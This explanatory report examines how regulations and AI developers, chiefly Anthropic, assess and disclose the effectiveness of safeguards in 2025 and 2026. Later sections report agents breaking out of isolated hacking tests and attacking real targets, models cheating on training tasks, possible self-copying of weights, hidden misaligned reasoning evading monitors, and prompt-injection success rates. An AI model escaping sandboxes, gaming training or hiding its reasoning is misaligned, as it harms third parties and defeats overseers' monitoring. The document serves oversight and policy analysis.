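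Independent evaluators can check some of this after release. Unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, its developer must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can then run the same tests with and without the safeguards. The developer generally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

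### Updates and readers

Safeguards can stop working over time, so Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. Examples include a serious incident or near miss, a change in the model's abilities, a new way of using it, and research showing that the original tests were misleading. If one of the conditions in the report is met, such as the publication of a method for beating the filter, the developer has to revise the report. Because it stated the conditions in advance, it will find it somewhat harder to argue later that the event was unimportant.

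The deadline is looser, since the developer must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". If it deliberately changes the model, however, it must reassess the risk before releasing the change. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A company could learn in the first week that its filter is failing and, depending on what counts as reasonable, leave the old assessment in place for some time. Under separate, tighter rules on serious incidents, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model and ten to report a death, and it must later explain any failure of its safeguards.

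The AI Office receives the full report by the time the model goes on sale, with redactions only where national security law requires them. If it believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days, as long as it gets an interim report immediately. The interim report must contain the justification for release and any major changes in the risk landscape, but the documentation of the safeguards can follow. People may therefore use the model for up to three weeks while the regulator has the safety argument but not the supporting evidence.

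The public gets much less, because developers have to publish a summary only if that is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They may leave out commercial secrets and anything that would help people defeat the safeguards, such as a list of a filter's known weaknesses. Leaving out such details is reasonable, but readers may not be able to tell from a "high-level" description which safeguards have been tested. Developers could fix this without revealing any secrets by stating, for each safeguard, whether anyone has measured its effect.

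The code depends on the AI Office to challenge weak justifications. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that the underlying rules took effect in August 2025 and that the AI Office could enforce them from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. The AI Office can fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Following the code does not prove that a company has complied with the Act, so a developer that completes every part of the report can still be in breach if its safeguards are inadequate.

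### American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, relies on public disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It covers *catastrophic risk*, roughly a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

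Each of these developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company assesses catastrophic risks, applies mitigations, and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe how the company uses outside parties to assess how well the mitigations work. When the developer releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators were involved.

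SB 53 requires developers to describe how they check their safeguards, but sets no standard for the safeguards themselves. A company can comply by putting only a weak test in its framework and carrying it out. The law also does not prohibit releasing a model whose residual risk is too high.

The law's main protection against unearned credit is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Consider three things a company might say about a new filter:

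- "Our filter reduces the risk of misuse to a negligible level." If nobody has tested the filter, this could well be misleading.
- "We have installed a filter and have not yet measured how well it works." This is accurate, and the developer is safe in making it.
- "We use a range of industry-leading safeguards." This tells readers almost nothing, and the state would find it hard to prove false.

The ban discourages the first statement but gives companies little reason to choose the second over the third. It also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely expected its filter to work has a possible defence. A court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to expect this without a test. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with more than $500 million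 in revenue.

Developers can also redact parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain the reason as far as they can and keep the full version for five years. California's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. To comply, a developer would have needed some basis for believing that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, not just a description of them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according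 to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its published framework can confirm that the company tested a safeguard as promised. To find out whether the safeguard works, the auditor would have to examine the test results or attack the safeguard directly.

### How the rules compare

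| Rule | What it demands about effectiveness | Who sees the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR impact assessment | Description. Security measures need regular testing, but the results need not be ready when the controller rates the risk | The controller, and the regulator if high risk remains or if it asks |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Description, mostly yes-or-no answers about whether processes exist | The public |
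| EU AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027) | Evidence from tests of the whole system, against thresholds set in advance | The provider, and regulators on request |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Description of human oversight and of the response if harm occurs | The organisation using the system, and a regulator, which it must notify of the results |
| EU Code of Practice | Evidence that safeguards are robust enough, with a safety margin for doubt, but no minimum test or margin | The AI Office in full, and the public in summary if necessary |
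| California's SB 53 | Description of how the developer checks its safeguards, with a ban on misleading statements | The public, with redactions. The state also receives summaries on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Description, on much the same lines as California | The public, with redactions, and the state |

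## How AI companies reported safeguards up to 2025

AI developers began publishing rules for their most advanced models in 2023, before the EU's code of practice and the American state laws existed. At first they promised safeguards for dangerous capabilities that they said their models did not yet have. In mid-2025 the leading developers began to rely on safeguards already in operation, so how well those safeguards worked now mattered to everyone else.

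### Promises about future models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first one in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies that companies had published by December 2025.

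Most of these *frontier safety frameworks* consist of if-then promises. The company names a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, tests its models for that capability, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it. All 12 companies promised measures against misuse, but only nine said when they would hold back a model because the measures were not ready, and eight said when they would stop developing one.

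Some companies promise safeguards without saying what they will build, which is vaguer than announcing a specific measure such as a filter. Amazon promises only to "apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, and OpenAI requires "robust and effective safeguards" without committing to particular ones. For the risk that a model might pursue goals of its own, Anthropic once deferred even its requirements, promising to specify them when models could do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

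Three companies also said their safeguards could depend on what competitors did, as Stein-Perlman (2025) points out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. OpenAI said something similar, but promised to announce the change and to remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind said its use of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones.

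When a company promises adequate safeguards but has not yet chosen them, an assessor can give the promise very little credit. Nobody can test the safeguards yet, and because the company decides what is adequate, it can keep its promise by installing weak ones.

In 2025, Anthropic described a measure already in operation: "We implement real-time classifier guards trained to block uses of concern." A *classifier* here is a separate AI model that screens what people ask and what the main model answers. Anthropic also disclosed that it exempted some users from these classifiers, so readers knew that the protection had gaps, but they would still need test results to know how many dangerous answers got through.

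### The change of argument in 2025

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or because safeguards prevent people from using those capabilities. Until May 2025, the leading developers argued that their models lacked dangerous capabilities, although Stein-Perlman thought the developers' test reports did not support this.

Four of them then changed their position within about three months and said that their best models might substantially help extremists, though not states, to make biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. xAI released Grok 4 in July and announced in August that the model needed safeguards.

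This made the quality of the safeguards much more important. A filter that never works does no harm if the model cannot help anyone build a weapon, but once the model can help, the risk depends largely on how often the filter fails. The developers also had to stop extremists from stealing the *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could run a stolen copy without any filter.

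### Precautionary classification

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that their models could help create biological weapons. Treating a model as having a dangerous capability because tests cannot rule it out, even though they have not proved it, is called *precautionary classification*.

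Anthropic sorts its models by AI Safety Level (ASL). It requires ASL-3 protections for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company started preparing these protections before it had a model that needed them, because it thought one of its next models might. It announced the protections on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2.

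OpenAI's corresponding category is "High". In biology and chemistry, it covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI applied the category as a precaution to ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. Under its framework, OpenAI could then release the product only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

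Precautionary classification labels the unmitigated risk conservatively, but it does not make the estimate of residual risk conservative, because the developer may still be too optimistic about its safeguards. Kern County, by contrast, was cautious about the measures themselves in its groundwater rating.

An invented example shows why caution about both capabilities and safeguards matters. Suppose testers think there is a 25% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. The developer treats the capability as certain, which quadruples its estimate of the unmitigated risk. It then assumes its safeguards stop 95% of misuse, although its tests support only 50%.

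| Approach | Capability | Misuse that gets through | Residual risk, as a share of the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence on both | 25% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Cautious about capability, optimistic about safeguards | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Cautious about capability, follows the evidence on safeguards | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The developer reports less than half the risk that the evidence supports, even though it classified the model cautiously.

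### What four companies disclosed about safeguards

The published evidence suggests that developers were less cautious about their safeguards than about their models' capabilities. The table marks a claim as *described* if the company explained how the measure works, *tested* if it published results, and *externally checked* if an outside organisation examined the evidence. The ratings of misuse safeguards and security follow Stein-Perlman's review.

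| Company | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Classifiers block help with biological weapons | Described and tested |
| OpenAI | Classifiers block help with biological weapons | Described and tested |
| Google DeepMind | Safeguards limit misuse | Barely described |
| xAI | Filters and refusals limit misuse | Refusals tested, filters not described |
| Anthropic | Security stops criminals from stealing the weights | Described in part |
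| OpenAI | Security sufficiently reduces the risk of theft | Not described |
| Google DeepMind | Security meets a named standard | Standard named, no supporting evidence |
| xAI | Security stops thieves not backed by a state | Not described |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 poses a very low risk of sabotage | Described, partly tested and externally checked |

Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their classifiers resisted attack, though not a complete safety case. He was less sure that companies always kept their safeguards on. Anthropic later acknowledged that its automatic screening for biological misuse covered much, but not all, of its employees' use of the models.

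Google DeepMind's report on Deep Think contained almost no information about safeguards and did not specify that classifiers blocked dangerous output. xAI said it had installed filters without explaining what they were. It reported that its models refused almost all harmful requests without the filters but gave no results with the filters on, so readers could not tell what the filters added. Stein-Perlman found that xAI's model answered direct questions about making a chemical weapon, although he acknowledged that xAI might have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

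The evidence on security was weaker. Stein-Perlman judged security on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which SL5 is the highest. He thought that 2025 models needed SL3, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them, and that only SL5 would give real assurance.

Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised cybercrime groups and corporate spies. But its standard excluded insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman objected that the exclusion probably covered many employees, and that an outsider could get in by hacking one of them. Anthropic had added the exclusion shortly before the standard took effect, and he presumed that the company could not have met the earlier version.

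OpenAI did not say which attackers it could stop. Google DeepMind claimed SL2, which Stein-Perlman found believable but too low. He considered xAI's claim very implausible because even large technology companies rarely have the level of security it claimed.

These are one critic's judgments from public documents. A company may have better security than it discloses, and it has good reason not to publish details that would help a thief. But an outside auditor could confirm the level of protection without revealing those details, and none of the four companies needed to keep secret which kinds of attacker it had prepared for.

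Developers have some reason to trust their misuse safeguards more than their capability tests. They can attack a classifier thousands of times but cannot ask a novice to build a biological weapon. They can also repair a faulty classifier or, as Stein-Perlman points out, stop offering the model widely. Neither step helps once someone has stolen the weights, so claims about security need stronger evidence than claims about classifiers, but in 2025 developers had less evidence for their security claims.

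Outside checks also covered a different danger. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, METR assessed whether the model posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", which made the evaluators more confident that the test results were not misleading. The assessment gave useful evidence about GPT-5's behaviour, but it did not show whether OpenAI's classifiers would stop an extremist.

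### Scores for the frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the commitments in the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores.

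The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and Cohere lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without new research.

Companies scored particularly poorly on safeguards. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard that its misuse safeguards had to meet, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks. None scored above 25% for showing that these safeguards were good enough for its own threshold. Only OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, described a process for outside verification of misuse safeguards, and both left it optional.

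A company may remove even a measurable threshold. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of its hacking abilities.

The scores measure what companies commit to in published documents, not how competently they carry it out. A company with good but unpublished safeguards would therefore score badly, and one that broke detailed promises could score well. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The authors disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, not its February 2026 rewrite.

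The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), also published in December, covers what companies do as well as what they promise. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on eight companies up to 8 November. It used 35 indicators in six areas, including test results and protection for whistleblowers. Eight outside experts graded the areas they knew about. Each area received at least three grades, which the institute averaged.

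| Company | Framework study, overall | Framework study, treatment of risks | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | C | C+ |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | D | D+ |

The two assessments rank these four companies in the same order, but they are not fully independent. The institute took its indicators for frameworks from SaferAI, although its own panel did the grading. The Index also partly rewards cooperation with the institute, since its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

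The panel's recommendations are more informative about safeguards than the grades. The panel asked Anthropic, the highest-scoring company, for clearer evidence that its safeguards and security could meaningfully reduce the risks they target, and asked OpenAI to demonstrate that its proposed measures would work in practice.

### What was known about effectiveness

Neither assessment measured how often safeguards fail. Bengio and colleagues reviewed the research on that question in November 2025 and concluded that the overall effectiveness of existing measures was uncertain. They found important gaps in the evidence from real use, partly because developers release and change models faster than researchers can test the safeguards under realistic conditions.

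AI companies report figures for *prompt injection*, in which attackers write inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards. In the companies' own measurements, attackers given ten attempts succeeded about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success. A company could then truthfully say that its model resisted about 93% of attacks, even though an attacker with ten attempts had about an even chance of succeeding. These figures cover attacks on models in general, so they do not give a failure rate for the classifiers that guard against biological weapons.

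Developers layer safeguards so that one may catch what another misses. Bengio and colleagues consider this much stronger than relying on a single layer, but they cite research in which attackers defeated several layers by designing an attack for each. They deferred discussion of a further layer, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to the report's 2026 edition.

The same review cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that had reported on their AI risk management. Few published their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls made a difference in the real world.

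### Anthropic's pilot risk report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October, argues that the residual risk is at a stated level. Bowman and colleagues present the report as practice for a future duty under the company's policy, and say they know of no similar document from another developer. It covers *sabotage*, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a weakness in software that Anthropic uses to build its next model.

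Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible". The company called the document a risk report rather than a safety case because the document described the existing risk and did not claim that this risk was within a limit set in advance.

The report examines nine ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe and rates each mitigating factor as weak, moderate or strong. One is that the model copies its own weights to an outside server. Anthropic rated the chance of detecting this as a strong factor, because the model made frequent mistakes and tended to reveal its plans in its written reasoning. It rated security as moderate. Limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access made theft difficult, but Anthropic had no direct test of whether the model could get past them.

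Anthropic gave lower ratings to its protection against a model leaking company secrets. Restrictions on internal access were only a weak factor, because most technical employees, and therefore the AI agents working for them, could see a lot of sensitive information. The ratings show which safeguards Anthropic relied on and which it considered inadequate, but they are judgments, and the report has no rule for combining them. The team that wrote it could not agree on a probability, so nobody can compare "very low" with a numerical limit.

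Anthropic put possible new safeguards in an appendix and did not count them towards its conclusion. Climate reporting rules require the same separation between adopted and planned policies. Anthropic estimated that a monitor covering most internal use and able to interrupt the model could reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten, and that ready-made monitors for experimental agents could reduce it by up to half. These estimates imply that Anthropic's existing monitoring left most of the avoidable risk in place.

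The report lists developments that would cast doubt on its conclusion, such as a model getting past ordinary security in a test, or the use of a new model where sabotage is possible and fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it does. By these criteria, the conclusion also covered Claude Opus 4.1, but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The report relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August, and by the time Anthropic finished it, the company had already released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, its newest models, without an equivalent assessment.

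An internal Anthropic team and METR reviewed the report. METR saw the unredacted text and some internal material and interviewed employees, but had to take many of the company's answers on trust. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) rates the quality of the reasoning and evidence for each main claim and states whether METR agrees with the claim. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant and 17 minor issues, of which three significant and nine minor ones remained after Anthropic revised the report.

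Anthropic and METR disagreed mainly about monitoring. Anthropic assumed that Opus 4 would usually reveal a harmful plan in its written reasoning, where a person or another model could notice it. METR thought the model might be able to hide simple misaligned reasoning, so Anthropic could be overconfident about what its monitors would catch. METR still agreed that the risk was low, because Opus 4's capabilities were limited and because of experience with earlier models. METR's agreement is therefore weak evidence that the monitoring worked, and Anthropic could not rely on that agreement for a much more capable model.

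## Risk reports and safeguard failures in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework for its promises about dangerous models, and committed to publishing a report on the risk from its models every three to six months. By August it had published two of these general reports and a separate one on a single model, and had issued corrections to two of the three.

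### What a risk report has to contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It requires each risk report to list the mitigations Anthropic has already implemented, "along with discussion of their effectiveness", and to assess the risk that remains after them. Plans go into a forward-looking part of the report and a separate public document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

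Each report describes Anthropic's position as of a *coverage date*, which can be up to 30 days before publication. The company added this rule in July so that its staff would not have to add last-minute changes to a long document. It can include later information but does not promise that this information is complete. The August report covered events up to 15 July, so it did not have to assess Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released later in July.

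The policy sets no standard of evidence for discussing a safeguard's effectiveness. Anthropic can comply by admitting that it has not measured the safeguard's effect or by describing the safeguard in general terms. If it later departs from a practice it has described, it must report noteworthy changes, generally in the next risk report, so readers might wait up to six months to learn that a safeguard had changed. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires an update within a "reasonable" time once something undermines the case for a model's safety.

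The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), shows why it helps to keep plans separate from current measures. One of its four subjects was the risk that well-resourced groups would use AI to create new kinds of chemical or biological weapon. For this risk, the summary table listed only one current measure, "ongoing capabilities monitoring", which does not stop anyone from using a model's abilities. It listed classifiers under future possibilities. Readers could therefore see that Anthropic's rating of "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" depended on its judgment that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was not yet capable enough to help such groups.

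### From commitments to goals

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 dropped that unconditional commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The policy now lists Anthropic's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following on its own.

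Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. One is when it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for that model's safety, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker. In April it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

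Anthropic's roadmap now lists future safeguards as goals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, notes that these are not hard commitments, although Anthropic says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company. In the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will try not to weaken goals just because it cannot meet them.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, including its key commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

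Both points seem right. The old promise encouraged readers to treat future safeguards as certain, and the rewrite showed that they were not. A list of goals more accurately reflects how much credit a planned safeguard deserves, which is none until it exists. But the old promise also required a release to wait until the safeguards were ready. The European rule for protected nature sites has a similar effect, because an authority that cannot count a planned measure must normally refuse permission. Under the new policy, Anthropic gives a planned safeguard no credit but can still release the model if its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the assessment.

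In April, Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that it had met two of its roadmap goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. These steps are useful, but neither shows that any risk has fallen. A company could meet every goal like these without learning whether its safeguards work.

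### The ratings from February to August

Anthropic's ratings rose over the six months, partly because its models became more capable and partly because it lost some confidence in its own assessments.

| Published | Risk | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible |
| 7 April | Harmful autonomous action by Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
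| 14 August | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| February | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| 14 August | The same risk as it stood in February, reassessed | Low |

*Misalignment* here means that a model acts against its developer's intentions or in a clearly objectionable way. The first three rows cover much the same danger, although Anthropic slightly changed the danger's name and definition. Anthropic attached no probabilities to the labels, so outsiders can't tell whether "higher than for previous models" means slightly higher or ten times higher.

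The April rating comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers only Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released to a small group of customers. The company separately assessed how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely such an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It thought Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model yet, but also found it much more capable, more autonomous and better at working around restrictions.

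The report contains a good example of how to describe an untested measure. Before training a model, Anthropic screens the training tasks for any that the model could pass by cheating. The company wrote, "We have not quantified the effectiveness of this evaluation pipeline." It added that the screening had found numerous faulty tasks but missed others, which it discovered from the model's behaviour during training. Readers therefore knew that the screening did some good but missed an unknown share of the faults.

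Anthropic described another safeguard less carefully. Three days after publication, it corrected the report to make clear that its hostile tests of the system that monitors training had covered only one key component. A successful test of one component is weak evidence about the whole system if an attacker can avoid that component. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider them a significant danger with this model, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be "insufficient for more capable future models".

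The policy's thresholds also changed. Until May, the threshold for new weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant groups. Now the AI must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a detailed account of the August report, says that Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one.

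Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August report, Mowshowitz accepts expert substitution as the main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. He also expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. A threshold is more informative if it stays the same while the models change. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether a model is still below it because of the model's abilities or because the company edited the threshold.

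Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. Its models would now cross the threshold if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reached double its earlier rate and automated research was a plausible major cause. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's products. The company says its research is significantly faster as a result, though not yet twice as fast.

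### Test environments that were not isolated

AI developers test dangerous abilities, such as hacking, in environments that are supposed to be cut off from the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages with one another and about 700 had joined the attack.

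Anthropic began checking its own test records two days after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which its models had hacked real targets. The office of US Rep. Casar published a letter in which legislators pointed out that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. They asked Anthropic to publish a full timeline and all of METR's findings from a planned independent review.

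An isolated test environment is itself a safety measure, and developers had relied on it. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed sandboxing among the measures that block harmful actions during training and evaluation. Anthropic's earliest known incident happened the same month. The company already had the records it needed to find the fault, but nobody examined them closely enough until a competitor had a similar failure. Staff at the Buncefield fuel depot also believed that a safety switch was working when it was not.

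These incidents also weakened the argument behind Anthropic's misalignment rating. The coverage date was 15 July, before the disclosures, but the company took them into account anyway. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a guide to that part of the August report, explains that Anthropic estimated the risk from each kind of misalignment by multiplying three factors:

**expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm not prevented**

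This is the ordinary residual risk formula, with the unmitigated risk split into its probability and its severity. Anthropic applied it to misalignment that it had already observed and to two kinds that it might have missed:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, across many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
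| Unknown, only in particular situations | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with probability | Low |

Most of these ratings depend on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they are doing. If that is true, the absence of warning signs is reassuring. If it is false, Anthropic has underestimated both the probability of misalignment and the share of harm it would fail to prevent. Suppose it estimates these at 1% and 10%, for a product of 0.1%. If the true figures are 10% and 100%, the product is 10%, a hundred times the estimate. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic acknowledges this dependence in the report.

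Anthropic also argued that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, that many would take place where the company was monitoring, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. If monitoring has a one-in-five chance of catching each attempt, and the chances are independent, it will catch at least one of ten attempts about 89% of the time. But it will catch none if the attempts happen where there is no monitoring, however many the model makes. Mowshowitz asked why readers should trust Anthropic to notice a misaligned model when it had missed the hacking incidents.

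Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic still thought its arguments "likely" supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because of uncertainty. People inside the company, including senior staff, disagreed about the change. Mowshowitz, who found several of the arguments weak, said he would have chosen "low" even if he had accepted them all.

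The higher rating is conservative in the sense used in environmental reviews, and it seems justified. The incidents may have revealed little about whether Claude has dangerous goals, but they showed that Anthropic could miss harmful actions for months, which is a reason to give its monitoring less credit. When Anthropic published the report, it also had not yet reviewed the records of another cybersecurity incident, which involved its Mythos 5 model and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

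### Eleven months without classifiers

The other correction concerned the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on its human feedback platforms, where people talk to the models and rate their answers to produce training data. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access during those eleven months and generated around 133 million exchanges. The fault also kept this traffic out of the company's usual review systems.

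The February report had listed the classifiers as a current measure and said that Anthropic assessed them through hostile testing and rewards for people who found weaknesses. That may have been accurate, but such tests show how often a classifier fails while it is running, and here it was not running. Anthropic later wrote that in February it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It therefore credited the classifiers with protecting its models as a whole when they covered only part of the traffic.

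After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, examine everything people had written on the platforms in those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the 378 chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations contained information that could serve both harmless and harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short.

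That is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed few dangerous conversations. Reading the flagged conversations can reveal false alarms but not misses. Reading a random sample of the unflagged ones would not help much either, because misuse is likely to be very rare. If staff read 2,995 unflagged exchanges and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all unflagged exchanges were harmful, but 0.1% of 133 million is 133,000. A better test would be to mix known harmful conversations into the data and count how many Sonnet 5 flags.

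Anthropic changed its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", even though it had found no sign of serious misuse. A rating describes what could have happened given the protections in place, so discovering that a protection wasn't working should change the rating even if no harm occurred.

The gap closed in April, but Anthropic did not publicly correct the February rating until 14 August. Its policy allowed the delay because the company can report such changes in its next regular risk report.

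A second incident involved the same platforms. In April, someone outside Anthropic warned the company that a few contractors had used its models for purposes other than their assigned work. The unauthorised access lasted several weeks and, for about two of them, included Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it and said that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. Because the response began only after a tip-off, the 90 minutes don't show how quickly Anthropic would have found the problem itself.

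Anthropic's broadest conclusion was that, because of the discovery, "there is an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A company cannot list unknown gaps, but it can give less credit to safeguards whose coverage it has not checked. Anthropic said it had published the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps in their own systems. Such candour may put a company at a disadvantage, since a developer that never checks its safeguards' coverage can go on reporting "very low" risk. Mowshowitz, usually a severe critic, thought better of Anthropic after reading the report because the company had disclosed alarming information it could have withheld.

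### What outside reviewers can check

METR has published the most detailed outside review of these reports. In May, METR (2026) assessed the part of the February report on *automated R&D*, the risk that AI could speed up research enough to upset the balance of power or escape human control. Anthropic had rated this risk as very low, but METR found that the report did not adequately support that rating.

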